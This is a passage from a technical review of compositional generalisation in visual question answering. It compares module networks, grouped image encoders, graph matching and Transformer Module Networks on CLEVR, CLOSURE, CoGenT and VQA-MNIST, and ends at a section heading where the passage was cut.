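Bogin and colleagues used no programs. Their network, Grounded Latent Trees, works through the question from short phrases to long ones. For each phrase it computes a vector for its meaning and a probability that the phrase refers to each object in the image. For example, "red" might pick out two objects, "cylinder" three, and "red cylinder" the one object in both groups. To combine two neighbouring phrases, the network can keep one group of objects, intersect the two, merge them, or run a general visual step for relations such as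 "same size as". It tries every way of splitting a phrase in two and averages the results, so ordinary training on answers can adjust the tree gradually, without REINFORCE.

This network scored 99.1% on CLEVR and 96.1% on CLOSURE, slightly more than Vector-NMN with correct programs. Its success depends on restricting what each step receives. When Bogin and colleagues let every word's vector depend on the whole question, accuracy on CLEVR was still 98.9%, but accuracy on CLOSURE dropped to 87.5% on average and varied widely between runs. When they kept only the general visual step, which can do the work of all the others, CLOSURE accuracy fell to 83.8%. Akula and colleagues found instead that access to the question helped, but their modules worked from predicted programs, which were often wrong.

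The design has drawbacks. Its object detector needed 5,000 fully labelled scenes, and its steps for merging and intersecting groups closely match the "or" and "and" in the test, although it still averaged 91.8% without them. It also assumes that a question's meaning can be built up from neighbouring phrases. In "What is the most common shape?", the words "most common" require grouping the objects by shape, counting each group and comparing the counts, but no phrase in the question names those steps. Such cases are frequent in the crowdworkers' questions in CLEVR-Humans, on which it scored 76.2% after further training, five points below MAC.

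## VQA-MNIST and CoGenT: how finely to divide the work among modules

Of the two module types in SQOOP, Find uses the same filters for every word, while Residual has separate filters for each one. An intermediate design could use one module for all colours and another for all shapes. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, tested whether this helps. They gave every network the correct program and varied only which steps share weights. Dividing the work helped most in the image encoder, which module networks usually leave undivided.

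### Three degrees of modularity

D'Amario and colleagues compared three degrees of modularity at each of three stages (the image encoder, the intermediate modules that carry out the program's steps, and the classifier):

- **All:** every step uses the same weights.
- **Group:** related steps share weights, so there is one set for all colours and another for all digits.
- **Sub-task:** each step has its own weights, so even "green" and "blue" are separate.

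The question "Is the green object left of the 2?", asked about a picture of two handwritten digits, has a tree layout in which "green" and "2" feed into "left of". With a shared encoder, both object steps receive the same image features. With grouped encoders, the "green" step receives features from a colour encoder and the "2" step from a digit encoder. With a separate encoder for each step, questions about blue objects don't train the encoder for "green". The network has the same three intermediate modules in every case, and only the weight sharing differs.

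For the intermediate stage, D'Amario and colleagues designed a module that combines Find and Residual:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1^g * (\gamma_w \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2^g * [s^0; s^1] + b_2^g)) + b_1^g\big)$$

The filters $W^g$ and biases $b^g$ belong to group $g$, and the vector $\gamma_w$ adjusts them for word $w$. If all words are in one group, this is the Find module.

### VQA-MNIST

The main test, VQA-MNIST, uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit has one of ten categories (0 to 9), five colours, three sizes and three levels of lighting, which makes 21 attribute values and 10 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 450 combinations. There are four kinds of question, all with yes or no answers. The first two ask about one attribute ("Is there a green object?"), one with a single digit in the picture and the other with two. The third asks whether digits in two separate pictures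 share an attribute, and the fourth asks about the positions of two digits.

D'Amario and colleagues made six training sets for each kind of question, each with 210,000 examples but with different numbers of combinations. In the least varied set, every attribute value occurs in at least one combination. Their sampling procedure needs 10 to 18 of the 450 combinations for this (2 to 4%), so a network might see green only on a large, bright 7 and a small, dark 3. They tested the networks on combinations that were in none of the six sets. They chose the training settings using only familiar combinations, which avoids the tuning on test data that weakened results on VQA-CP.

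Every design scored close to 100% on new pictures of familiar combinations. On new combinations, accuracy could be very low when training covered few combinations, even though these pictures are among the simplest in VQA. The designs with grouped encoders did best on all four kinds of question, and the design that shared everything did worst. Some gaps between designs were about 15 points. Using separate weights for each step at all three stages was better than full sharing but clearly worse than grouping.

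Grouping only the encoder worked better than sharing the encoder and grouping both later stages. Dividing only the classifier made no difference. Using a separate encoder for each step worked better than using one shared encoder, but worse than using grouped encoders.

Grouped encoders also let the question influence image processing earlier. A shared encoder produces the same image features for every question, whereas with grouped encoders the step determines which encoder processes the image. This earlier influence cannot alone explain why grouped encoders generalised better, because using a separate encoder for each step makes image processing depend even more on the question at the same stage, and that design generalised less well.

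### Ten times as many examples

Finer division leaves each module with fewer training examples, which could explain why separate weights for each step did worse than grouping. To check this, D'Amario and colleagues trained on 2.1 million examples of the same combinations for two of the four kinds of question. Accuracy on new combinations did not improve, and designs with grouped encoders still did best. These were single runs, and some stopped early, although their training error had levelled off.

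This matches the finding by Uselis and colleagues, whose networks still lost 60 to 80% in accuracy on new combinations after training on four times as many images. In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (2023), Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues found the same with full CLEVR-style questions. For each of 29 pairs of attributes, such as "rubber" and "cylinder", they removed every scene and question containing that pair from training. As they added data, the generalisation gap of LXMERT, a Transformer for images and text, settled at 5 to 6 points.

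The gap was larger when the two attributes had fewer possible combinations. It settled at 7 to 14 points when there were only six, as for material and shape, and was usually close to zero when there were 16 or more, as for size and colour. Tensor-NMN, the module network with grid outputs, showed the same pattern on complex questions, so modules did not remove the need for varied data.

### Why separate encoders might help

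D'Amario and colleagues did not examine what their encoders had learned, so any explanation is an interpretation. Suppose most green digits in training are 7s and most 7s are green. A filter that detects green 7s then helps to answer both "Is it green?" and "Is it a 7?", so training on both questions favours that filter in a shared encoder. The filter may respond poorly to a green 3. Training an encoder only on colour questions gives little benefit to filters that detect the digit's outline, because colour is enough to answer them.

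Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) provide some support for this account in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They trained networks to name both an object and the angle it was photographed from. Two separate networks did much better than one network with shared layers on new pairs of object and angle, although the shared network was as good or slightly better on familiar pairs. Doubling the width of the shared network did not help, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from having more neurons.

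They then measured how specialised each neuron was. For a neuron that responds mainly to one category of object, the score is

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{S \cdot I}, \qquad S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min})$$

$\hat a$ is the neuron's average activity for its preferred category and $\bar a$ its average for the others, so $S$ measures selectivity. $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are the neuron's highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewing angles, so $I$ measures how little its activity depends on the angle. A neuron that averages 0.8 for one car model and 0.2 for the rest has $S = 0.6$. If its activity for that model stays between 0.7 and 0.9, $I = 0.8$ and $\Gamma \approx 0.69$. Neurons in separate networks had higher scores, and the scores rose along with accuracy on new pairs. This is a correlation, but the explanation predicts it.

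Separate encoders do not rule out the shortcut, because the digit encoder still receives a colour picture and could learn that green means 7. Yi and colleagues used greyscale images for NS-VQA, which was a stronger remedy because the network that identifies shapes had no colour to rely on.

The reason grouping beats a separate encoder for each step is less obvious. One possibility is that an encoder for "green" alone can rely on anything that separates the few green digits in training from the rest, including their outlines. A colour encoder has to distinguish five colours across all the digits, so outlines are less useful to it.

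A model can also keep attributes apart without separate weights. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examines CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models pretrained on images and text. Their encoders represent different attributes along nearly perpendicular directions, and the more fully a model does this, the better it generalises to new combinations of attributes.

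### SQOOP with two objects

The original SQOOP was too easy for comparing degrees of modularity, because Find and Residual trees were both almost perfect on it. D'Amario and colleagues made a version in which each picture contains only the two characters in the question, and each character appears with only one partner in training. If D always appears with G, the module for D has to distinguish D from G but never has to ignore any other character. Testing on D and K then presents a new pair in both the image and the question.

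These are the accuracies on new pairs, in per cent:

| | Five objects | Two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, Find modules | 99.8 | 84 |
| Tree, Residual modules | 99.96 | 88.5 |
| MAC | 84 | 66 |
| FiLM | 70 | 77 |

Separate weights for each word improved results by 4.5 points in the harder version, but both trees have a shared image encoder and neither groups its modules, so this experiment does not test the main finding from VQA-MNIST. Find and Residual differ in structure as well as in weight sharing. On VQA-MNIST, networks with separate weights for each step did about equally well with either structure, but there was no such check on SQOOP.

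Unlike the other networks, FiLM did better with two objects than with five. Fewer distractors may have made the pictures easier for it, and that benefit may have outweighed the loss of variety.

### Grouped encoders on CoGenT

D'Amario and colleagues then applied grouped encoders to Vector-NMN. They divided CLEVR's functions into eight groups: colours, shapes, materials, sizes, spatial relations, counting, logical operations and the initial `scene` step. Each group has its own encoder, so `filter_color` and `query_color` both receive features from the colour encoder. The encoders are only partly separate, because each consists of two convolutional layers on top of the same pretrained features.

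They trained on CoGenT's Condition A and tested on Condition B, where cubes and cylinders swap colour palettes. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages of five runs:

| | Shared encoder | Grouped encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar palettes, all questions | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Swapped palettes, all questions | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Naming a shape | 40 | 52 |
| Naming a colour | 60 | 67 |
| Same size? | 75 | 88 |
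| Same material? | 74 | 84 |
| Same colour? | 74 | 80 |
| Same shape? | 89 | 79 |
| Counting | 70 | 71 |

The lower rows all refer to the swapped palettes. The generalisation gap shrank from 24.8 to 17.1 points, but nearly half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on familiar scenes. D'Amario and colleagues attribute this drop in accuracy to a trade-off between familiar and new combinations, which Madan and colleagues had also observed.

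Grouping helped most with naming shapes and with comparing sizes or materials. The gain on naming colours is less certain, because the shared-encoder version with batch normalisation scored 66% on colours, almost the same as grouped encoders. It scored only 41% on shapes.

Accuracy fell only on questions that compare shapes, possibly because the network got better at recognising shapes. Suppose a network identifies spheres by their outline but tells cubes from cylinders by colour. On the swapped palettes it calls every cube a cylinder and every cylinder a cube. It names only the spheres correctly, about a third of the objects, but it still answers "Do these have the same shape?" correctly, because it gives two cubes the same wrong label. FiLM's scores fit this closely, at 36% for naming shapes and 97% for comparing them. A network that relies less on colour may recognise one cube but call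 the other a cylinder, and so wrongly answer "no". Nobody has checked the individual errors, but if this explanation is right, the drop from 89% to 79% does not mean the network got worse at recognising shapes.

Other systems have scored higher than 77.3%, the best result in this experiment. A tree-structured network in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) scored 83.5% on Condition B, and a standard Transformer trained by Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2022) scored 78.9%. These systems differ in many ways, so their scores do not undermine the comparison between shared and grouped encoders, but they show that a system can reach this level without grouping.

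Changing the image encoder makes sense because the main difficulty in CoGenT is recognising the objects. In *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* (2018), a module network that received correct object labels instead of detected ones answered the Condition B questions perfectly.

Training on a small set of examples with the missing combinations helps far more than grouping does. The module network in *Transparency by Design* scored 75.4% on Condition B at first, and 96.3% after further training on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from that condition. But this approach requires knowing which combinations are missing, and for photographs there are too many to collect.

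CoGenT is also a little easier than its description suggests. As Berlot-Attwell and colleagues note, it withholds combinations from the training images but not from the questions. A training question can therefore mention a cyan cube even though no training scene contains one.

### Choosing the groups

D'Amario and colleagues chose the groups by hand, and two of them were colour and shape, the attributes that CoGenT recombines. They say that practical systems would need to find the groups automatically. A poor choice could remove the benefit, according to a mathematical analysis by Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*. They studied simplified linear networks on tasks where some outputs depend on reusable features and others identify each example as a whole. A module generalised systematically only if the division completely separated the two kinds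 of output.

They found a similar effect in an ordinary convolutional network. It had to name each digit in a picture of three digits and identify the whole number, from 0 to 999. When the two tasks shared layers, learning the whole numbers interfered with naming the digits in new pictures. Splitting the network into two halves, one for each task, brought the test error on the digits close to zero.

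More recent work reduces the number of extra parameters that separate encoders need, but still requires knowing the attributes in advance. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained networks to name all the labelled attributes in an image, without any questions. A separate network for each attribute generalised much better than a single network but needed 300 to 600% more parameters. Separating only the first layer and the final classifiers added 6 to 16%. On new combinations in CLEVR images, this partial separation raised the share of fully correct answers from 24.7% to 54.3%, about the same as with separate networks (54.0%). On MPI3D, another image dataset, it gained only 12 points, compared with 29 for full separation.

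### When the questions change

All these tests of grouped encoders change the images and use familiar kinds of question. In a pilot experiment, D'Amario and colleagues trained Vector-NMN with grouped encoders on ordinary CLEVR, then tested it on CLOSURE. Even with correct programs, it did worse than the original on all seven kinds of question:

| | Shared encoder | Grouped encoders |
|---|---|---|
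| "And" | 86.3 | 65.8 |
| "Or" | 91.5 | 70.3 |
| "Or" with a spatial phrase | 88.6 | 65.2 |
| Spatial inside matching | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| Matching inside spatial | 98.7 | 94.0 |
| Comparison | 98.5 | 89.8 |
| Comparison with a spatial phrase | 98.4 | 90.2 |

The average fell from 94.4% to 80.6%. Grouping lowered accuracy on CoGenT's familiar scenes, and if it also does so on ordinary CLEVR questions, that could explain a few points, but hardly drops of more than 20 points.

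D'Amario and colleagues suggest that having more modules increases the number of different networks a program can produce. If training covers only some kinds of program, the networks for new kinds may differ more from the trained ones. On an "or" question with a matching phrase, for example, the size, shape and logic encoders all contribute to one answer, in an order that never occurred in training. With a shared encoder, at least the image features stay the same from step to step. The pilot tested only one grouping, so a different grouping might avoid the problem. But a system for ordinary use has to handle new objects and new kinds of question together, and no experiment here tested grouped encoders on both at once.

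## Multimodal graph networks: matching words to objects

The grouped encoders of D'Amario and colleagues helped with new objects but did worse on new kinds of question. Saqur and Narasimhan (2020), in *Multimodal Graph Networks for Compositional Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, tried to improve both with one change. They blamed the failures on the lack of a representation linking individual words to objects. Their system, the Multimodal Graph Network (MGN), builds one graph from the question and another from the image, then matches the two. It beat the systems they compared it with on both kinds of new combination, but there is good reason to doubt that the matching caused the gain on new questions.

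### The argument for finer links

Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. To answer a question about a new combination, a system has to link each word or phrase to the objects and attributes it describes.
2. Existing systems lack a representation that supports such links. Some compress the whole picture into one vector. Module networks and NS-VQA do better, but cope badly with longer combinations of phrases.
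3. A graph has a separate node for each thing, so a new combination consists of familiar nodes with different connections.
4. Matching the two graphs node by node should therefore improve generalisation.

The second premise describes older networks better than the ones that failed on CLOSURE. Of those that failed, FiLM and MAC keep a grid of image features, and MAC compares this grid with selected words at each step. NS-VQA keeps a separate record of each object.

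Saqur and Narasimhan's argument also differs from the one about early and late fusion. Theirs concerns the size of the units that the network joins, while the other concerns when the question first affects the image processing. Malinowski and Doersch's early-fusion network is coarse because it attaches one vector for the whole question to every location. MGN's fusion is fine-grained even though it happens late, after the network has finished analysing the image.

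### From two graphs to a program

Saqur and Narasimhan use the example "Is there a yellow rubber cube behind the green cylinder?" MGN processes it as follows:

1. **Question graph.** A parser built for CLEVR's language finds the objects and attributes, which become nodes, and the relation "behind", which becomes an edge.
2. **Image graph.** A pretrained object detector lists each object's attributes and position. The attributes enter the graph as words, such as "green" and "cylinder", and the same language model supplies the starting vectors for both graphs.
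3. **Message passing.** A small network updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. It has two layers, so information can travel two steps along the edges. Both graphs share its weights.
4. **Matching.** MGN multiplies every question node's vector by every image node's vector to get a table of scores, then normalises the table.
5. **Program.** MGN summarises the matched graphs in one vector and passes it to a program generator, along with the question. Ordinary code then runs the program, as in NS-VQA.

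If $H_s$ has one row for each question node and $H_t$ one for each image node, the fourth step is

$$\hat\Phi = H_s H_t^{\top}, \qquad \Phi = \mathrm{sinkhorn}(\hat\Phi)$$

Sinkhorn normalisation rescales the table until each row adds up to 1 and no column adds up to more than 1. Each phrase's weights over the objects then add up to 1, and two phrases cannot both match the same object with full weight.

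To see this in numbers, treat each phrase and each object as a single node, and suppose that a score simply counts the attributes they share. The scene contains a blue metal sphere, a green rubber cylinder and a yellow rubber cube:

| | Blue metal sphere | Green rubber cylinder | Yellow rubber cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green cylinder", score | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "yellow rubber cube", score | 0 | 1 | 3 |
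| "green cylinder", match | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| "yellow rubber cube", match | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The cylinder scores 1 against "yellow rubber cube" because it is also rubber. The matches in the first row come from raising $e$ to each score, which gives 1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing by their total of 9.4. The second row works the same way. The columns add up to about 0.15, 0.90 and 0.95, so no further rescaling is needed.

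These scores would be the same even if training had never included a yellow cube, because "yellow" and "cube" each add to the score separately. This is the design's appeal, although a trained network may not learn such a simple score.

MGN then uses the matches as weights. For "green cylinder", it averages the object vectors with weights of 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the result mostly describes the cylinder. MGN then pools these fine-grained matches into a 100-number summary of the whole question and image, and the program generator receives this summary rather than the table of matches.

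### Captions and CLOSURE

The first test asked whether a caption such as "large red rubber cube" was true of an image containing one object. As in CoGenT, cubes and cylinders swapped colour palettes between training and test. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| | Familiar palettes | Swapped palettes |
|---|---|---|
| Network without attention | 99.3 | 77.5 |
| Network with attention | 99.4 | 79.7 |
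| MGN | 99.6 | 98.2 |

The gain is large, but the test is easy for a system that already has the object's labels. In the conference reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer pointed out that the task comes down to checking whether four attributes in the caption match four in the image. The two other networks had to recognise those attributes from image features. MGN's detector may also have been trained on the withheld combinations, and the same doubt applies to the RAMEN study.

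CLOSURE is the harder test, because the questions change and the detector's labels help much less. MGN averaged 80.87% over the seven kinds of question, 3.68 percentage points above NS-VQA's 77.19%. Saqur and Narasimhan's abstract gives the improvement as 4.77%, which is the relative gain. They found that MGN did fairly well on all seven kinds, including the "and" and "or" questions, on which NS-VQA did worst.

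A gain of this size could easily be due to chance. In Bahdanau and colleagues' experiments, NS-VQA's scores on the three kinds of "and" and "or" question had standard deviations of 18, 28 and 27 points between runs. Even if its seven scores varied independently, their average in a single run would have a standard deviation of about six points. Saqur and Narasimhan do not report the spread of MGN's scores on CLOSURE.

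MGN and NS-VQA were also trained differently. MGN's program generator was trained first on correct programs, using 270 questions from each of CLEVR's 90 question families, and then with REINFORCE, using the answers. Without REINFORCE, MGN scored 72.18%, five points below NS-VQA's 77.19%. The same reviewer asked whether REINFORCE explained the improvement, but dropped the objection on learning that NS-VQA uses it too. The original NS-VQA does, but the objection still seems to stand. The 77.19% matches the average of Bahdanau and colleagues' results to two decimal places, and they trained their generator on all 700,000 correct programs, listing REINFORCE only for later training on CLOSURE examples.

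Saqur and Narasimhan also pretrained MGN on the correct links between phrases and objects. Without any supervised pretraining, its average fell to 65.25%, but that version also lacked the early training on correct programs, so the drop does not measure the effect of the links alone.

### Is matching what helps?

A bigger problem is that a CLEVR question has the same correct program whatever the image. "How many cubes are left of the red ball?" needs the same program whether the scene has two cubes or none. Knowing which objects match "cubes" therefore gives the program generator no information about the correct program beyond what is already in the question. The question graph could still help, because it shows which phrases relate to which. If so, the improvement comes from the hand-built parser, and a version of MGN that used only the question graph should do about as well. The ablations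 in the main paper do not test this, because they remove stages of training and leave the matching in place.

Results from other systems suggest that links between words and objects are neither necessary for success on CLOSURE nor enough to ensure it:

| System | Links between words and objects | CLOSURE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Berant's parser | none while it translates the question | 98.8 |
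| Bogin and colleagues' tree network | every phrase to every object | 96.1 |
| Vector-NMN with correct programs | no explicit links | 94.4 |
| Tree network with sequential phrase vectors | every phrase to every object | 83.5 |
| MGN | every question node to every image node | 80.9 |
| BERT with the question and a list of objects | free to form any link | 63.3 |

Herzig and Berant's parser nearly closed the gap without using the images to translate questions, so the program generators' failures need not have a visual cause. Vector-NMN also did well once it had the correct programs, even though its modules pass on only one vector for the whole image. Saqur and Narasimhan blame this kind of global representation, but it seems to do little harm when the network applies the right steps in the right order.

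The last row shows Herzig and Berant's network that answered directly, without writing a program. BERT received a separate vector for each object along with the question's words, so attention could link any word to any object from the first layer. It still did badly on CLOSURE, so fine-grained representations of both language and vision were not enough. Saqur and Narasimhan could reply that BERT was not explicitly trained to form the right links, whereas MGN is.

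Bogin and colleagues provide a closer test of that reply, because their tree network uses its matches between phrases and objects to find the answer. When they encoded each phrase with a recurrent network, instead of building its vector from those of shorter phrases, accuracy fell by nearly 13 points on CLOSURE but by less than two on CLEVR. The network still matched every phrase to the objects, so the way it built the phrase's meaning also mattered.

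The same kind of failure occurs in tasks without images, where missing links between words and objects cannot be the cause. Herzig and Berant tested program generators on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. A standard generator scored 78.5% on an ordinary split of the data and 46.0% when the test programs had new structures. Their own parser scored 86.1% and 82.2% on the same two splits. Bogin and colleagues trained a Transformer on arithmetic expressions such as 2 + 3 × 4, always with the same operator in three chosen positions. When the test swapped those operators, the Transformer's accuracy was 2.9%, compared with 98.4% for their tree network.

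Matching may still help when recognising objects is the difficult part. Saqur and Narasimhan did not test MGN on photographs, where a detector would make more mistakes and a parser would face far more varied language. The chair who accepted the paper for NeurIPS named its reliance on synthetic data as the main concern.

### Giving each module more context

Akula, Jampani and colleagues identified a related problem in module networks. Their example is a module for "smallest", which should find a tiny sphere for "the smallest thing among the spheres" but may need to find a medium-sized one for "the metallic sphere smaller than all the large cylinders". A module that receives only the word "smallest" cannot distinguish these cases, so the researchers let the image and the whole question guide its convolutions.

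Unlike the main MGN paper, theirs removes parts of the guidance one at a time. Akula and colleagues report these accuracies on CLOSURE:

| Version | CLOSURE (%) |
|---|---|
| Guidance from the image, the question and the module's own argument | 88.0 |
| Without the module's argument | 82.1 |
| Without the image | 80.2 |
| Without the question | 78.8 |
| Guidance from the module's argument only | 61.5 |
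| Full guidance, but with ordinary convolutions | 62.1 |

This is better evidence for joining language and vision closely, because the version with both scores about eight points higher than the version with neither. Combining language and vision early also helped a little. The network scored 88.0% when it attended to the image and the words jointly, compared with 86.1% when it encoded the words first and then applied them to the image.

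The last row shows that how the guidance is applied also matters. In that version, the same guidance scaled the module's activations up or down, much as FiLM does, and nearly all of the benefit disappeared.

The result without the image is harder to interpret. The guidance works through differences between neighbouring cells, so if it came from words alone and was the same everywhere, it would leave an ordinary convolution unchanged. The paper does not explain how this version produced guidance that varied across the picture.

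Results on CLEVR-Ref+, where the task is to find the object a phrase describes, fit the idea that modules need context. In their supplement, Akula and colleagues compared each module's output with the correct output on phrases that pick out a single object. Guidance raised accuracy from 38.8% to 51.5% for ordinal words such as "third", whose meaning depends heavily on the rest of the phrase. For colour words, which depend on it much less, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.7%.

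They also built a harder test from new combinations of familiar phrases and from small edits that change which object is correct. Other systems lost up to 18 points on this test, while theirs lost less than five. A separate paper, *Mind the Context* (Akula, Gella and colleagues, 2021), also studied context in module networks for this task and reported gains of up to 10.4 points on another such test.

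### Changing only the question encoder

Another way to separate language from fusion is to change only the question encoder. KV and Mittal (2021) did this in *On the Significance of Question Encoder Sequence Model in the Out-of-Distribution Performance*, using UpDn, the RAMEN comparison's attention network for photographs. They kept its image features, attention and fusion, which multiplies the question and image vectors element by element.

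Three of their four encoders were existing designs: a recurrent network, BERT, and the question encoder from LXMERT, which had been pretrained on images and text. The fourth, which they designed themselves, treats each word as a node connected to every other word and learns a weight for each connection. A convolution over three words at a time then adds information about word order. This graph encoder needs no parser and does not match words to objects.

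They tested the encoders on VQA-CP and on the ordinary VQAv2 validation set. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Question encoder | VQA-CP, all | VQA-CP, yes/no | VQA-CP, number | VQA-CP, other | VQAv2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 39.87 | 44.95 | 12.97 | 44.22 | 63.33 |
| BERT | 40.16 | 43.87 | 13.20 | 45.41 | 65.42 |
| LXMERT's encoder | 41.05 | 43.46 | 13.54 | 46.22 | 65.75 |
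| Graph encoder | 45.88 | 59.03 | 18.34 | 46.43 | 62.51 |

The graph encoder scored six points higher than the recurrent network on VQA-CP and less than one point lower on VQAv2. KV and Mittal conclude that the choice of encoder matters a great deal for generalisation. But about two-thirds of the gain came from yes/no questions, on which Teney and colleagues' guessing program scored 83% without using the image. On the "other" questions, the graph encoder scored only 0.2 points higher than LXMERT's. VQA-CP tests how models handle changed answer frequencies, not new combinations, so these results cannot show that a graph encoder would help on CLOSURE.

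A second experiment gives more direct evidence of the encoder's effect. BERT and LXMERT's encoder both add a learned vector to each word to mark its position in the question. KV and Mittal suspected that these vectors made it easier to guess an answer from the opening words, so they tested trained networks on VQAv2 with only openings such as "What color is". With LXMERT's encoder, the network scored 39.5% on the openings, or 60% of its accuracy on full questions. When they trained it without the position vectors, it scored 34.2%, or 53% of its full-question accuracy. Accuracy on full questions fell by less than a percentage point, so the network depended less on the opening words even though the fusion had not changed.

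## Transformers with and without modules

MGN links words to objects at one stage and then pools the result into a summary. A Transformer, the design behind most pretrained VQA systems since about 2019, can form such links again in every layer. Poor fusion does not seem to be the whole problem, though, because when Yamada and colleagues trained a standard Transformer on CLEVR, it scored 97.4% on CLEVR but 57.4% on CLOSURE, close to FiLM's average.

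### How a Transformer joins words and image

A Transformer represents each word and each part of the image as a vector, called a token. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted average of all the tokens:

$$x_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_v x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_q x_i)\cdot(W_k x_j)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The learned matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ determine how well token $i$ matches token $j$, $W_v$ determines what token $j$ contributes, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors compared. Each layer has several sets of these matrices, called attention heads, which run in parallel.

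For the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the token for "cylinder" could first attend to the grey cylinder and encode its position. In the next layer, the token for "behind" could get that position from "cylinder", and in a later layer the token for "cube" could use it to find the right cube.

Yamada and colleagues' standard Transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each and divides the image into 150 cells. For an eight-word question, each head computes about 25,000 attention weights. Any word can connect to any cell, so the question can influence the image features from the first layer on. But the network is still generic, with no modules specialised for particular subtasks.

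Some Transformers fuse language and image later than this. Jensen and Plank (2022), in *Fine-tuning vs From Scratch*, distinguish single-stream designs, which process word and image tokens together, from two-stream designs such as LXMERT, which process words and image regions separately before connecting them.

### Modules made of Transformer layers

Yamada and colleagues also built a Transformer Module Network (TMN), in which each module is a small Transformer. For CLEVR it has 26 modules, one for each function, and each module has a single layer. The correct program determines which modules the network uses. For "How many red balls are there?", it works like this:

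1. The network starts with the 150 image tokens and a "head token", which is their average and will eventually hold the answer.
2. The module for `filter_shape` receives these tokens and one for its argument, "sphere". Attention lets the word change the image tokens, for example by marking the cells that contain balls.
3. The module for `filter_color` receives the changed tokens and the argument "red", and can mark the red balls.
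4. The module for `count` updates the tokens again, and a classifier reads the answer from the head token.

A longer program produces a deeper network. When a program has two branches, TMN can run all the modules in one chain or process the branches separately and merge them, which gives a tree.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The second Transformer receives the correct program, as a sequence of tokens, instead of the question. For GQA, the table includes only the four kinds of question that also occur in GQA-SGL.

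| | CoGenT A | CoGenT B | CLEVR | CLOSURE | GQA | GQA-SGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 97.5 | 78.9 | 97.4 | 57.4 | 67.6 | 47.7 |
| Transformer with programs | 97.4 | 81.7 | 97.1 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 |
| TMN, chain | 97.9 | 80.6 | 98.0 | 90.9 | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| TMN, tree | 98.0 | 80.1 | 97.9 | 95.4 | 65.2 | 53.7 |
| Vector-NMN | 98.0 | 73.2 | 98.0 | 94.4 | – | – |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 76.2 | 99.7 | 53.3 | – | – |

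On CLOSURE, the tree scored 31 points higher than the Transformer that received the same programs, so the difference cannot come from translating the question. MDETR did worst of all on CLOSURE, although it is a Transformer pretrained to match phrases with image regions, the kind of link Saqur and Narasimhan thought was missing.

Modules gave no such advantage on CoGenT, where the new combinations are in the image. All the Transformers and TMNs used the same image features, and D'Amario and colleagues had found that the image encoder matters most for this kind of test.

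Yamada and colleagues' attention maps suggest why the standard design fails on new questions. One CLOSURE program counts the things that are either cubes or spheres of the same material as a large cube. It has to find the matching spheres before `union` can add them to the cubes. The Transformer with programs attended to `union` and `count` at the same layers as it did for a similar CLEVR question, and attended to `same_material` only afterwards. Its layers seem to have learned to handle operations in an order that suits familiar questions. This is one example, but it fits the scores on "or" questions, where the Transformer with programs got 39.7% and the tree got 89.5%.

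TMN's results also weaken Bahdanau and colleagues' case for small module outputs. Its modules pass on 150 image tokens of 768 numbers each, more than four times as much data as Tensor-NMN's modules do, and only the first module receives the original image. Yet TMN generalised slightly better than Vector-NMN.

### Specialised modules or a suitable layout?

TMN differs from the standard Transformer in two main ways. The program determines the sequence of modules, and each module has its own weights for its function. To separate these effects, Yamada and colleagues changed how the chain version assigns functions to modules:

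| What determines the module | Number of modules | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function | 26 | 98.0 | 90.9 |
| A group of similar functions | 12 | 98.1 | 93.7 |
| A random group of functions | 12 | 97.9 | 93.0 |
| The position in the program | 12 | 92.2 | 68.4 |

In the last version, the number of steps still depends on the program, but the first step always uses the first module, whatever function the step performs. Accuracy was about 25 points lower than with grouped functions on CLOSURE, but only about six points lower on CLEVR. The network therefore needs specialised modules as well as the right length. The version with 12 grouped modules has as many layers of parameters as the standard Transformer, so its advantage does not come from size.

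Random groups worked almost as well as sensible ones, so the benefit here seems to come from each function keeping the same weights wherever it occurs in a program. In the VQA-MNIST image encoders, by contrast, sharing weights among related steps helped.

Layout still matters when the modules are specialised. The tree scored 4.5 points higher than the chain on CLOSURE. Nearly all of that gain came from the two kinds of "or" question, whose programs have two branches to merge. Accuracy on these rose from 77.8% to 89.5% and from 72.7% to 90.1%. The tree's advantage is much smaller than on SQOOP, perhaps because TMN's chain passes on a token for every part of the image.

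Yamada and colleagues also tried giving the standard Transformer as many layers as the program has steps, without specialised modules. Accuracy on CLOSURE fell from 64.5% to 60.2%. When each layer received only its own step of the program, accuracy fell to 43.6%, but that version scored only 56.8% on CLEVR, so it had not learned the original task. Depth made little difference for a Transformer that received ordinary questions, which scored 60.6% on CLOSURE with six layers and 56.1% with three.

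### Photographs and GQA-SGL

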